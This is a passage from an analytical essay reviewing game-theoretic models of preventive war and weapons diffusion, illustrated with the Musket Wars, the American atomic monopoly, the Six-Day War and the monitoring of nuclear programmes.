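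Revenge and greenstone could explain why the tribes fought, and muskets why so many people died. The armed tribes' first targets could help distinguish this account from Bas and Coe's. If the main motive was prevention, the tribes should have first attacked the neighbours most likely to get muskets next. If it was *utu*, they should have first attacked those who had wronged them. Bas and Coe do not make this comparison, so the Musket Wars show that their mechanism is plausible but not that it caused the fighting.

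### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and expected to lose much of its power when the monopoly ended, but it did not attack. Bas and Coe explain this by American estimates of λ. In October 1946, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that they then moved towards the later date. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The analysts repeated the estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Burr (2009) found in declassified records that they gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet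 test.

In the model's terms, the United States thought that λ would stay close to zero until 1950 and then rise slowly until about 1953. An A with such beliefs can put off both war and preparation for it for several years. The Soviet Union then succeeded early, as a B with a low λ sometimes does.

Soviet secrecy was one reason for the error. Analysts had hoped to follow the programme through scientific publications, but useful ones had stopped appearing. They also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project. But Steury describes good evidence that the analysts disregarded. From early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal,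 and the shipments were enough to extract up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have that much uranium. A's estimate of λ therefore depends partly on B's secrecy and partly on whether A interprets its evidence correctly.

Most historians who have asked why the United States did not attack have looked at the costs of war rather than the expected date of the Soviet bomb. One group stresses material costs. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, and the Americans had too few bombs and too little information about where to drop them. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study of the likely effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. The report predicted that the attacks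 would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight.

Bas and Coe reply that these costs were partly a choice. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the United States greatly strengthened its forces in just two years. They argue that it could have done the same from 1946 to 1948, but stayed unprepared because it believed it had time.

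Others put more weight on moral costs, arguing that Americans would not have supported an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study prepared for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, concludes that an aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason for restraint. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the late 1940s. He also shows that the aversion was far from universal. In 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the passages for the president's attention. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, that the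 impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think. Still, preventive war never became official policy, and in 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he publicly recommended it.

A high cost cA, whether material or moral, raises the λ at which A attacks and can rule out an attack altogether, while a low estimate keeps λ below the threshold. Bas and Coe concede that they cannot tell from their model whether high costs or a low estimate held the United States back. They claim only that poor preparation and public moral doubts fit both explanations, so neither proves that the costs were decisive. Michael Gordin, a historian they cite, considers the lack of preparation the most important reason but adds that the distant date also discouraged an attack.

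Other evidence counts against the idea that Washington was waiting for the right moment. A government that planned to strike when the Soviet bomb was near would have needed to know when that was. Yet Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Air Force began building a detection system in 1947, and one of its aircraft picked up the fallout from the Soviet test. But such a system can detect a bomb only after it has exploded. By then the monopoly has ended, and in Bas and Coe's model the warning is too late to be of any use.

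The period after the test is more ambiguous. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If the United States had only been waiting for the threat to become imminent, it had a reason to attack in those years, but it did not. Bas and Coe treat the discovery of the test as the moment when power shifted, partly because the Soviet Union had delayed the test until it had material for more bombs. American perceptions give this view some support, since Air Force intelligence believed in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already reach the north-western United States. If A believes the shift is complete, even wrongly, it no longer has a reason for preventive war.

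It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union kept its progress secret to avoid being attacked. Burr, following the historian David Holloway, writes that Moscow kept the secret because it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. The American response supports this explanation. In April 1950 officials proposed a massive increase in military spending in a paper known as NSC 68, partly to offset the effects of the Soviet bomb. Bas and Coe count this late build-up as evidence that Washington had been postponing the expense of preparing for war, but one would expect the same build-up from a country that had never meant to attack and now had to defend itself against a nuclear rival.

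## War before either side has the weapon

The northern Maori tribes and the United States each had a new weapon before their rivals did. Bas and Coe also solve their model for the stage before either side has the weapon, when either may get it first. In the model, this stage can be more dangerous than the monopoly that follows, even though neither side has a monopoly to defend yet.

### The expected shift

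Let p00 be A's chance of winning a war while neither side has the weapon, and p01 its chance when only B has it. As before, p10 is its chance when only A has the weapon and p11 its chance when both do. In each period A gets the weapon with probability λA and B with probability λB. The balance can therefore change in three ways, because A alone, B alone or both may succeed. The expected shift Δp is the average change in A's chance of winning over the next period:

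Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00).

If Δp is negative, the future favours B. In one of Bas and Coe's numerical examples, λA = 0.1 and λB = 0.2, so B is twice as likely as A to succeed in any period.

| Who succeeds next period | Probability | A's chance of winning afterwards | Change | Contribution to Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8% | 0.85 | +0.25 | +0.020 |
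| B alone | 18% | 0.15 | −0.45 | −0.081 |
| Both | 2% | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.002 |
| Neither | 72% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.063, so A expects to lose about six percentage points next period. Most likely nothing will change, and A may even gain.

### What A gains by waiting

Proposition 5 covers the case in which Δp is zero or negative. War occurs if and only if

p00 − cA − [δ/(1 − δ)]Δp > 1 + δS.

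The term S is A's expected surplus. A settlement saves the costs of fighting, and the surplus is the part of this saving that A can keep. It is (cA + cB)/(1 − δ) if A keeps the whole saving from some point onwards, and zero if war breaks out at that point. S is the average surplus over the three possible arrivals, weighted by their probabilities. When a later war is more likely, S is smaller and A gains less by waiting.

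The condition for war under a monopoly has the same form. In that case the surplus is always at its maximum, because peace is certain once B also has the weapon.

In the example, δ is 0.9 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, so a full surplus is worth 2. Whichever side gets the weapon first attacks, because the other would have a chance of catching up in each period, 30 per cent for B and 25 per cent for A. The two sides settle only if both succeed at once, so S is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. A attacks now because the left side of the inequality, 0.5 + 9 × 0.063 = 1.067, is greater than the right side, 1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 1.036.

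Suppose that A's chance of catching up with an armed B were 10 per cent instead of 25, with everything else unchanged. B would then not fight for its monopoly, because it does so only if that chance is above about 18.5 per cent. Δp is still −0.063, but A now keeps a surplus of 2 if B succeeds first, so S rises to 0.40 and the right side to 1.36, and there is peace. In the original example, then, A attacks today because B would attack later to stop A from catching up, and A would be safer if it were worse at copying B's weapon.

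### Levy's claim restored

Many writers on preventive war, including Silverstone and Levy, count the fear of a later war among its motives. Levy cites Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, who in 1912 called war unavoidable and added "the sooner the better". He also thinks Frederick the Great's belief that war was inevitable was a major reason for the preventive motive in the Seven Years' War.

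Earlier formal models did not include A's fear that B would start a war. In Fearon's model, power shifts only towards B, so B expects its bargaining position to improve and has no reason to start a war. In Bas and Coe's model, power can shift in either direction. B may get ahead and then expect A to catch up, which gives B its own motive for the preventive war that A fears.

Levy allowed that both sides could have preventive motives, but he attributed this to a misjudgement by at least one side or to the two states measuring power in different ways. For example, France in 1870 may have feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. In Bas and Coe's model, neither side has to be wrong. A has the motive now, and B would have it if B got the weapon first.

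The prospect of a later war makes an unfavourable future worse, but it can lead a side to attack now only if that side already expects such a future. In another example, A and B are equally likely to get the weapon, and whichever gets it first will attack. Both foresee this, but neither attacks now, because neither expects to fall behind. When Δp is zero, the inequality can never hold, since p00 − cA is always less than 1.

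Bas and Coe claim to have restored Levy's argument only for arms diffusion. Moltke's fatalism is harder to derive from their model. If Russia was going to keep growing, it had no temporary advantage to protect, so it had no reason to attack Germany.

Conversely, war can break out now even if every later stage would be peaceful. Suppose that A has a 1 per cent chance of getting the weapon in each period and B has a 25 per cent chance, and that A's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 if only B had the weapon. A's chance of winning is then expected to fall by about 0.12, so A attacks. If B had got the weapon first, there would have been no war, because A would have been too weak to gain anything by fighting and B would have had little to fear from A, which would have had only a 5 per cent chance of catching up. The danger comes before either side has the weapon, when the side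 that is losing the race can still attack before its position worsens. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a similar danger before one state develops superintelligence.

### Known and unknown technologies

In the model so far, both sides know what the next weapon is, what it would do and how likely each of them is to get it. Bas and Coe think this is realistic when other states already have the weapon and have shown its effects. It is unrealistic when the next technology has not been invented. A and B then have to consider every technology that might come next, and most new military technologies change the balance between two states very little. The average shift over all these possibilities is close to zero, so there is no reason to fight.

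A little doubt about the next technology can prevent war. Suppose that, in the last example, A is unsure whether the next technology will be the decisive weapon or something with no military effect, and that the probabilities of arrival are the same in either case. A attacks only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that the decisive weapon comes next.

Bas and Coe conclude that wars over diffusion should be rare in periods when all the states in a region have similar weapons and nobody knows what will replace them. Such wars should be more common when a powerful weapon already exists elsewhere and is spreading toward the region, as muskets were in the early nineteenth century and nuclear weapons have been since 1945.

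A side that is already far ahead is an exception. In Bas and Coe's simulations of recurring technologies, it may attack before the next technology takes its advantage away. The side with poorer long-run prospects is more likely to do this, because it rarely has a favourable balance. Bas and Coe suggest that something similar may have happened in New Zealand. Before Europeans came, the tribes had no reason to expect sudden shifts in power. Muskets showed them that such shifts were possible and that other weapons might follow, and some tribes did use small cannons in the later years of the wars.

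### The Six-Day War

Bas and Coe's example of war before either side has the weapon is the June 1967 war, in which Israel defeated Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq in six days. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear weapons programmes, and both had seen how other states benefited from having the bomb. But Israel, with its reactor at Dimona, was much closer to getting one. In the model's terms, Egypt is A, Israel is B, and λB is far larger than λA. The expected shift in power therefore runs strongly against Egypt, which gave it a reason to attack.

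Israel struck first, however. Bas and Coe follow historians such as Shlomo Aronson, who argues that Israel feared an Egyptian attack on its nuclear programme and saw Egypt's troop movements into the Sinai peninsula as the prelude to one. On this reading, Egypt had the preventive motive, and Israel bombed the Egyptian air force preemptively to protect its reactor at Dimona. Levy also classifies Israel's attack as preemptive. Proposition 5 can explain only Egypt's motive. The model gives no advantage to the side that strikes first, so it cannot explain why Israel attacked before Egypt did.

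The aftermath fits the model better. Once Israel had nuclear weapons, it did not seriously consider attacking Egypt to keep its monopoly. Egypt was short of money and foreign help, so it had little chance of building its own. A year after the war, it signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

There is good evidence that Israel feared an attack on its reactor at Dimona. Cohen, in *Crossing the Threshold*, draws on Israeli military archives that the historian Ami Gluska had studied. In 1965 the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, worried that if Egypt bombed the reactor and Israel wanted to respond with war, the whole world might forbid it. Late in 1966 he cited the risk to Dimona as a reason to limit military action against Syria. Reconnaissance aircraft that Israel could not intercept flew over the reactor on 17 and 26 May 1967. Cohen argues that these flights dramatically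 affected how Israeli leaders saw the crisis.

It is much more doubtful that Egypt wanted a war over Dimona. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had publicly threatened preventive war in early 1966, and Cohen thinks Egypt may have come within hours of bombing the reactor in late May 1967, before Nasser called off the raid. But Elbahtimy (2018), in *Missing the mark*, concludes that the nuclear issue was marginal to Egypt's decisions during the crisis. He thinks Egypt slid into war through miscalculation, without a deliberate plan to destroy Dimona. He worked mostly from Egyptian sources, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019), which calls the contrast between Egyptian and Israeli perceptions "profound". Cohen and Elbahtimy could both be right about the raid, since Egypt could have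 listed the reactor as a target without having started the crisis because of it.

Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez make the boldest nuclear claim, arguing in *Foxbats over Dimona* that the Soviet Union provoked the crisis to destroy Israel's programme. Cohen calls their case circumstantial. Michael Oren, a historian of the war, found no documents to support it, according to the Middle East Forum's *The Soviets’ Six-Day War*. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) concludes that the Soviets did not intend to bomb the reactor. Gluska's archival work documents Israel's fears, but he still keeps to the traditional account of the war's origins, as the Middle East Quarterly's *The Israeli Military and the Origins of the 1967 War* (2007) points out. That account holds that a series of mistakes led to a war that neither Nasser nor the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had sought.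 The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* describes it as the conventional wisdom among historians. Bas and Coe acknowledge the dispute, citing Roland Popp, Guy Laron, and Yaacov Ro'i and Boris Morozov for other views, and say that they only want to explore the logic of one reading.

If Elbahtimy is right, Egypt hardly acted on its preventive motive, and its rival fought partly because it feared an attack that was not the purpose of Egypt's moves. That could easily happen between real governments, but not in a model where both sides know each other's costs and prospects.

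Cohen's account also raises a difficulty with the fixed arrival probabilities. He describes Eshkol as undecided about whether Israel should have nuclear weapons. During the crisis, Israeli teams improvised usable devices, apparently without a specific order from the top. Cohen even suggests that without the war Israel would have signed the treaty and stopped short of a bomb. If so, fear of an attack sped up development of the weapon that the attack would have been meant to prevent. The improvised devices also mean that Israel may already have had a crude weapon when the war began. American officials did not know this, and if Egypt did not know it either, the case still fits Bas and Coe's description in terms of what Egypt believed.

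### Wars that great powers cause elsewhere

Bas and Coe conclude that great powers develop new weapons to compete with one another, and that these weapons later spread to weaker states and upset the balance between them. Firearms were invented in China, but European states competing with one another developed them into the weapons that reached the Maori tribes of New Zealand. The United States built the atomic bomb to win a war against other great powers, and two decades later Israel and Egypt were both trying to get one. Great powers can therefore cause wars in places where they have no quarrel, in addition to any harm they do there by conquest or intervention.

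Deliberate arms transfers can also lead to war before any weapons arrive. If one side starts negotiating with a supplier, its rival sees a higher chance of a shift in power and has more reason to attack. A client that falls out with its supplier may also attack, to use its advantage before deliveries stop. Bas and Coe offer these as hypotheses to test, and note that statistical studies of conventional arms transfers and conflict have had mixed results.

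Levy gives an example from before the nuclear rivalry. In 1955 Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt. Israeli leaders already believed another war with Egypt was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. The sale gave them a strong preventive motive, which was part of the reason Israel attacked Egypt in 1956.

Bas and Coe advise a supplier that wants to avoid causing wars to change its deliveries slowly, match them to those of the other side's supplier, and hide any coming change as far as possible. Hiding a change helps only if the rival does not suspect a transfer it cannot see.

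## When the decision to arm can be hidden

Suspicion of this kind also matters when B builds its own weapon. In the models described so far, B never decides whether to arm. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. They add this choice to the model and let B hide it.

### The two-period game

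In the first period, B decides whether to pay a cost k for a weapon that will be ready in the second. A does not see the decision. If B has paid, A finds proof with probability m, and if B has not paid, A finds nothing. A then either attacks or proposes a division of the stake for that period. In the second period, A proposes another division, which depends on whether B has the weapon.

An attack achieves less here than in Bas and Coe's model, where the winner keeps the whole stake for good. Here, an attack stops B from arming, but B survives and bargains again in the second period. A and B therefore bear the costs cA and cB only in the period of the attack.

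Suppose, as before, that A's chance of winning is 0.8 if B is unarmed and 0.5 if B has the weapon, that δ is 0.9, and that an attack costs each side 0.05. Let k be 0.08. A makes the offers and never gives B more than its war value, which is 0.15 without the weapon and 0.45 with it. Over the two periods, A gets

- 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.615 if it keeps the peace and B is not arming
- 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.515 if it attacks
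- 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 1.345 if it keeps the peace and B is arming.

Attacking therefore leaves A better off by 0.17 if B is arming and worse off by 0.10 if B is not. The weapon is worth 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 to B today. If A attacks, B loses only the 0.08 it has spent on arming, because A's peaceful offer was worth no more to B than war.

The outcome depends on k, m, the discounted shift in power E = δ(p − p′), and the combined cost of an attack C = cA + cB. Here E is 0.27 and C is 0.10.

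### Arming in full view

If A is certain to see B's decision, there is no war. A would attack if B armed, because E is larger than C. B knows this, so it does not arm. The same fall from 0.8 to 0.5 led to war when B's power grew on its own, because B could not stop that growth.

Debs and Monteiro prove that peace always follows when A can see B's decision, though B sometimes arms. If E is less than k, B gains too little from the weapon to build it. If E is more than k but less than C, B arms openly and A tolerates it. In the example, this happens if the weapon would reduce A's chance of winning by between about 0.09 and 0.11. A's threat of war deters B from pursuing anything more powerful, so the large, rapid shifts in power that cause war in Powell's models do not occur.

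Deterrence does not require perfect detection. If A attacks only when it has proof, B gets away with arming with probability 1 − m. It stays unarmed if

(1 − m)E ≤ k,

which in the example means that m must be at least about 70 per cent. The delay between paying for the weapon and having it is essential, because A has to be able to act on its proof before the weapon is ready.

### Arming in secret

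Below 70 per cent, B would arm if A always waited for proof, so no pair of fixed plans is stable and both sides choose at random between their options.

Let m be 50 per cent. When A finds nothing, it must be indifferent between attacking and waiting, so it must believe the chance that B is arming is C/E = 0.10/0.27, or about 37 per cent. For that belief to be correct, B must arm 54 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, B then arms in 54, and A finds proof in 27 of them. A finds nothing in the other 27, or in the 46 cases in which B is not arming. B is therefore arming in 27 of the 73 cases in which A finds nothing, which is 37 per cent.

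B must also be indifferent between arming and not arming. If r is the probability that A keeps the peace after finding nothing, then 0.5 × r × 0.27 must equal 0.08, so r is 0.59. When A finds no evidence of arming, it therefore still attacks 41 per cent of the time.

Out of 100 cases, there is a war in 57, B gets the weapon in 16, and B stays unarmed and at peace in 27. In 19 of the 57 wars, B was not arming. In general,

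- B arms with probability q = C/[mC + (1 − m)E]
- A keeps the peace after finding nothing with probability r = k/[(1 − m)E]
- war occurs with probability 1 − k/[mC + (1 − m)E].

The table shows what happens as detection improves.

| Chance of detection | B arms | A attacks if it finds nothing | War | Share of wars that are mistaken | B gets the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 70% | 70% | 63% | 11% |
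| 25% | 44% | 60% | 65% | 52% | 13% |
| 50% | 54% | 41% | 57% | 33% | 16% |
| 70% | 66% | 1% | 47% | 1% | 20% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection always lowers both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. The share falls because attacks without evidence become rarer, so a larger share of the remaining wars follow proof that B was arming. Attacks without evidence are still mistaken just as often. In the example, 63 per cent of them hit a B that was not arming, whatever the level of detection.

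The formulas also imply that, as detection improves, B arms more often and ends up with the weapon more often, until detection is good enough to deter B altogether. Finding nothing reassures A more when its intelligence is good, so B can arm more often before A becomes suspicious enough to attack. A government that raised its chance of detection from 25 to 70 per cent would fight fewer wars but face more armed rivals, and a further small improvement would then stop both war and arming. No real government knows m precisely enough to rely on such a sharp threshold.

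Bas and Coe assumed that B will always try to get a weapon that is worth its price if nobody can monitor B. In this game, B arms only 37 per cent of the time even when A can see nothing, because A would certainly attack if B always armed.

A larger shift in power makes B arm less often but makes war more likely. If the weapon would reduce A's chance of winning to 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the chance of detection is again 50 per cent, B arms 36 per cent of the time. A attacks on weaker suspicion, so the chance of war rises to 71 per cent, and more than half of the wars are mistaken.

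A cheaper weapon also makes war more likely. If k is 0.04 instead of 0.08, B still arms 54 per cent of the time, but the chance of war rises from 57 to 78 per cent. B has less to lose by arming, so A has to attack more often to keep B indifferent between arming and not arming. This effect depends on the details of the model, and Meirowitz and Morelli, who study how outsiders might intervene in such rivalries, find instead that making arms more expensive makes destructive wars more likely.

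A is never deceived in this game. It knows the odds when it attacks, and it attacks because it has no evidence either way. Real intelligence services also raise false alarms, which the game excludes. False alarms would disturb the peaceful result, because if A were sure it had deterred B, it would dismiss every alarm as false, and B could then arm. The effect is small if false alarms are rare. In the example, if A detects arming 90 per cent of the time and receives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the cases where B is not arming, war breaks out about 1 per cent of the time.

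### Why effective attacks hit the wrong target

Debs and Monteiro also solve a version without a fixed end. Each period is like the first period above until B arms or A attacks. Once B has the weapon, it keeps it. If A attacks, B cannot try to arm for the next N periods, and then the game starts again. Debs and Monteiro call N the effectiveness of a preventive war.

In the model, a government with more effective attacks faces rivals that arm less often, and because they do, a larger share of the wars are mistaken. The longer an attack keeps B unarmed, the more A gains by attacking a B that is arming, so A needs less suspicion to attack. B therefore has to arm less often to keep A undecided. A still attacks without evidence as often as before, because that frequency depends on B's incentives and not on N, so a larger share of its attacks hit a B that was not arming.

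Suppose δ is 0.8, the weapon again reduces A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, an attack reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, k is 0.2 and the chance of detection is 30 per cent. If an attack keeps B from arming for one period, B arms in 39 per cent of the periods in which it can, and 58 per cent of the wars are mistaken. If an attack keeps B from arming for five periods, B arms in only 13 per cent of the periods in which it can, and 86 per cent of the wars are mistaken. The chance of war in a period in which B can arm falls only slightly, from 79 to 77 per cent. No real pair of states fights this often, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

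More effective attacks also make war possible in more situations. If an attack gave only a brief respite, A might decide it wasn't worth launching and let B arm. Debs and Monteiro use their argument to explain why powerful states attack weak ones on ambiguous evidence, and apply it to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In this longer game, A could instead pay B to stay unarmed by giving it more than its war value in every period. With the numbers above, B would need at least 0.15 extra per period, because it could take the money and still try to arm in secret. A would pay at most 0.13 if an attack's effects last one period, and only 0.07 if they last five, because a more effective attack is a better alternative to paying. Debs and Monteiro show that the two sides may fail to agree here even if both are very patient, although patience often helps to sustain cooperation in repeated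 games.

### When both sides choose their strength

Rivals may randomize how much they arm even if neither can hide anything. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), two countries simultaneously decide how much to spend on arms. Each then sees the other's forces and decides whether to attack. The winner of a war takes part of the loser's future income, and in the basic version the two countries cannot bargain.

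If war is very costly, there is peace. If it is very cheap, even equally strong countries fight, to avoid paying for arms in the future. Between these extremes, lasting peace is impossible except in special cases. If both countries kept equal forces and never fought, either could save money by cutting its forces slightly, because the small advantage this gave the other would not be worth a war. But if each kept cutting, one would eventually become weak enough to attack.

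Each country therefore chooses at random among several levels of arms. Jackson and Morelli prove that these levels must include "doves", which never attack but are sometimes attacked, and "hawks", which sometimes attack but are never attacked. They must also include "deterrents", middling levels that are more than a country needs against a weak rival but enough to stop a strong one from attacking. The mixture can also describe how arms vary across many countries that each buy them without knowing which rival they will face, in which case no country has to literally randomize.

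In these models, whether war occurs depends heavily on the timing of decisions. In an earlier model by Powell, countries take turns arming, so each can respond to the other's last move, and they reach a permanent stalemate without war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that war becomes unavoidable if a country can still change part of its arming when its rival responds.

In their model, war becomes less likely when extra arms do more to raise a country's chance of winning, because the two countries more often choose forces that offset each other. In Debs and Monteiro's game, by contrast, a more powerful weapon makes war more likely, because only B can arm and nothing offsets the weapon.

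In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that arm in secret and then bargain under the threat of war. Neither has private information at the start. But if some level of arms were sure to keep the peace, a state could secretly spend less and still have peace. Each therefore keeps the other uncertain about its strength, and bargaining sometimes fails as a result. Fearon explained why states do not share private information about their strength, but he took the information itself as given. Meirowitz and Sartori explain why states would create it and why they spend so much on keeping military secrets.

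The wars in these two models are not preventive in Debs and Monteiro's sense, because forces are ready as soon as a state pays for them and A has no chance to attack while a weapon is still being built. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, though, secrecy can cause war even when the only thing each side doesn't know is what the other has just done.

### Doubt about aims

In all these models, A knows that B's interests conflict with its own. In *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019), A instead sees that B is growing stronger but does not know whether B's goals are compatible with its own. B can try to reassure A by cooperating, but a hostile B also has a reason to cooperate, so that A will leave it alone until it is strong.

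Yoder argues that A can hedge by containing B to a limited extent, short of war. A hostile B then gains less by pretending to be friendly, since A restrains it anyway, so cooperation becomes a more credible sign of good intentions. Yoder finds that this signal is informative enough for A to forgo preventive war even if the coming shift in power is large. Hedging also leads friendly states into some needless competition. In his account, preventive war is rational only if A knows that B's goals conflict with its own.

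That is the situation in Debs and Monteiro's game, so Yoder's remedy does not solve their problem. It does narrow the range of cases to which their game applies. A government that is unsure of its rival's aims as well as its programmes can contain the rival for a time and learn from how it responds, an option that their model leaves out.

### A single attempt

In Debs and Monteiro's basic game, B has one chance to arm and is certain to succeed unless A attacks. The game is therefore open to Bas and Coe's criticism that single-attempt models leave B no progress to hide.

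The longer version of the game addresses only part of this objection. B can try again after an attack, but each attempt still takes exactly one period and cannot fail. If B arms in secret, it goes from having nothing to having a finished weapon, with no intermediate stage at which A could catch it.

In the proliferation chapter of Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), Coe and Bas consider the existing models too simple to explain the long, erratic dealings of the United States with Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The United States watched these countries' nuclear programmes for years and sometimes came close to attacking, but then the crisis faded and negotiations continued. Coe and Bas also doubt that governments play mixed strategies. In their model, the uncertainty comes instead from chance, which governs both B's progress and what A learns about it. The same is true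 of the published version, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016).

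## Watching a weapons programme and choosing when to strike

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, A knows that B is trying to build the weapon, but not how far B has got. Bas and Coe divide the programme into two stages. For a nuclear weapon, the first stage might be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and the second turning it into a working bomb. B can get stuck at either stage for years or pass through both quickly, and A only occasionally finds out which stage B has reached.

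### Two stages and occasional reports

At the start of each period, A may receive a report on B's stage. A then either attacks or proposes a division of the stake for that period. An attack leads to a decisive war, and so does B's refusal of a proposal. If B accepts, it can work on its programme. Three probabilities determine the result:

- ε is the chance that B, if it is at the first stage, passes it in a given period.
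- λ is the chance that B, if it has passed the first stage, completes the second. B can do both in the same period, so it can go straight from the first stage to a finished weapon with probability ελ.
- σ is the chance that A learns B's current stage at the start of the next period.

The reports are always correct, and both sides see them. The programme costs B nothing, both sides know all three probabilities, and A learns at once if B gets the weapon.

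Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that λ and σ are both 0.3. In each period that B starts at the first stage, it has a 6 per cent chance of getting the weapon, a 14 per cent chance of moving to the second stage and an 80 per cent chance of staying where it is. As in earlier examples, the weapon would reduce A's chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.5, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 per period, and δ is 0.9.

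If A knows that B is at the second stage, A faces a constant risk λ of permanently losing its advantage. Its choice is the same as in Bas and Coe's model of a monopoly, and the same condition applies. With these numbers, A attacks if λ is above about 14 per cent, so at 30 per cent it attacks as soon as it has proof that B is at the second stage. If λ were below 14 per cent, A would tolerate a programme at the second stage and therefore also one at the first, and B would eventually get the weapon without a war. The rest of the model concerns programmes that A would attack if it knew they had reached the second stage.

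### Why B keeps investing

Bas and Coe prove that when the two sides have no deal, B works on the weapon in every period, whatever stage it has reached. Having no deal means that A's plan does not depend on whether B has been investing, so B has no reason to hold back. In a separate article, Bas and Coe ask when a deal could change this. Evidence that B is investing is decisive in Debs and Monteiro's game, but it is useless to A here because A already assumes that B is investing.

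It is less obvious that B should want to leave the first stage, since A attacks immediately if it finds B at the second. But B can get the weapon only by passing the first stage at some point, and standing still does not make A more patient. Once B is at the second stage, its chance of finishing before A finds proof is at most

λ/(λ + σ − λσ),

or 59 per cent in the example. B cannot improve these odds by putting off the attempt.

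The prospect of getting the weapon also makes B willing to accept less in the meantime. War is worth 0.15 per period to B, while having the weapon would be worth 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, gaining the extra 0.30 in every period is worth 3 in total. Even at the first stage, a 6 per cent chance of this gain in the next period is worth 0.9 × 0.06 × 3 = 0.162 today, slightly more than the 0.15 that B gives up by accepting nothing now. In this example, A therefore keeps the whole stake until B gets the weapon or A attacks.

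### How suspicion grows

Suppose A last knew for certain that B was at the first stage, and has since gone i periods without a report. These are silent periods. B has not finished the weapon, because A would know if it had, so only two possibilities remain. B may have failed to pass the first stage in every period, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁱ. Or it may have passed at some point and then failed to complete the second. Adding up all the periods in which it could have passed gives

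S = Σ ε(1 − ε)ⁱ⁻ʲ(1 − λ)ʲ, for j from 1 to i,

where j is the number of periods in which B has tried and failed to complete the second stage. A's suspicion, its estimate of the chance that B is at the second stage, is

S/[(1 − ε)ⁱ + S].

After one silent period, S is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so suspicion is 0.14/(0.80 + 0.14), or about 15 per cent. The table's last column combines the two possibilities into the chance that B gets the weapon in the coming period.

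| Silent periods | A's suspicion | Chance of a weapon in the coming period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 37% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 15.7% |
| 6 | 44% | 16.5% |

Suspicion never rises above about 58 per cent, however long the silence lasts. If B had reached the second stage long ago, it would probably have finished by now, so the absence of a weapon is evidence that B is still at the first stage. When ε is smaller than λ, suspicion levels off at (ε − ελ)/(λ − ελ).

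When the second stage is at least as hard as the first, suspicion instead approaches certainty, because B has most likely passed the first stage and got stuck at the second. With ε at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, suspicion reaches 77 per cent after five silent periods.

### When A stops waiting

A attacks when it has proof that B is at the second stage, or after k silent periods in a row. A report that B is still at the first stage resets the count. Unlike in Debs and Monteiro's game, A does not have to randomise, except possibly in a single period when it is indifferent between attacking and waiting. The statistical tests in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* support the general pattern of waiting until B seems close to success.

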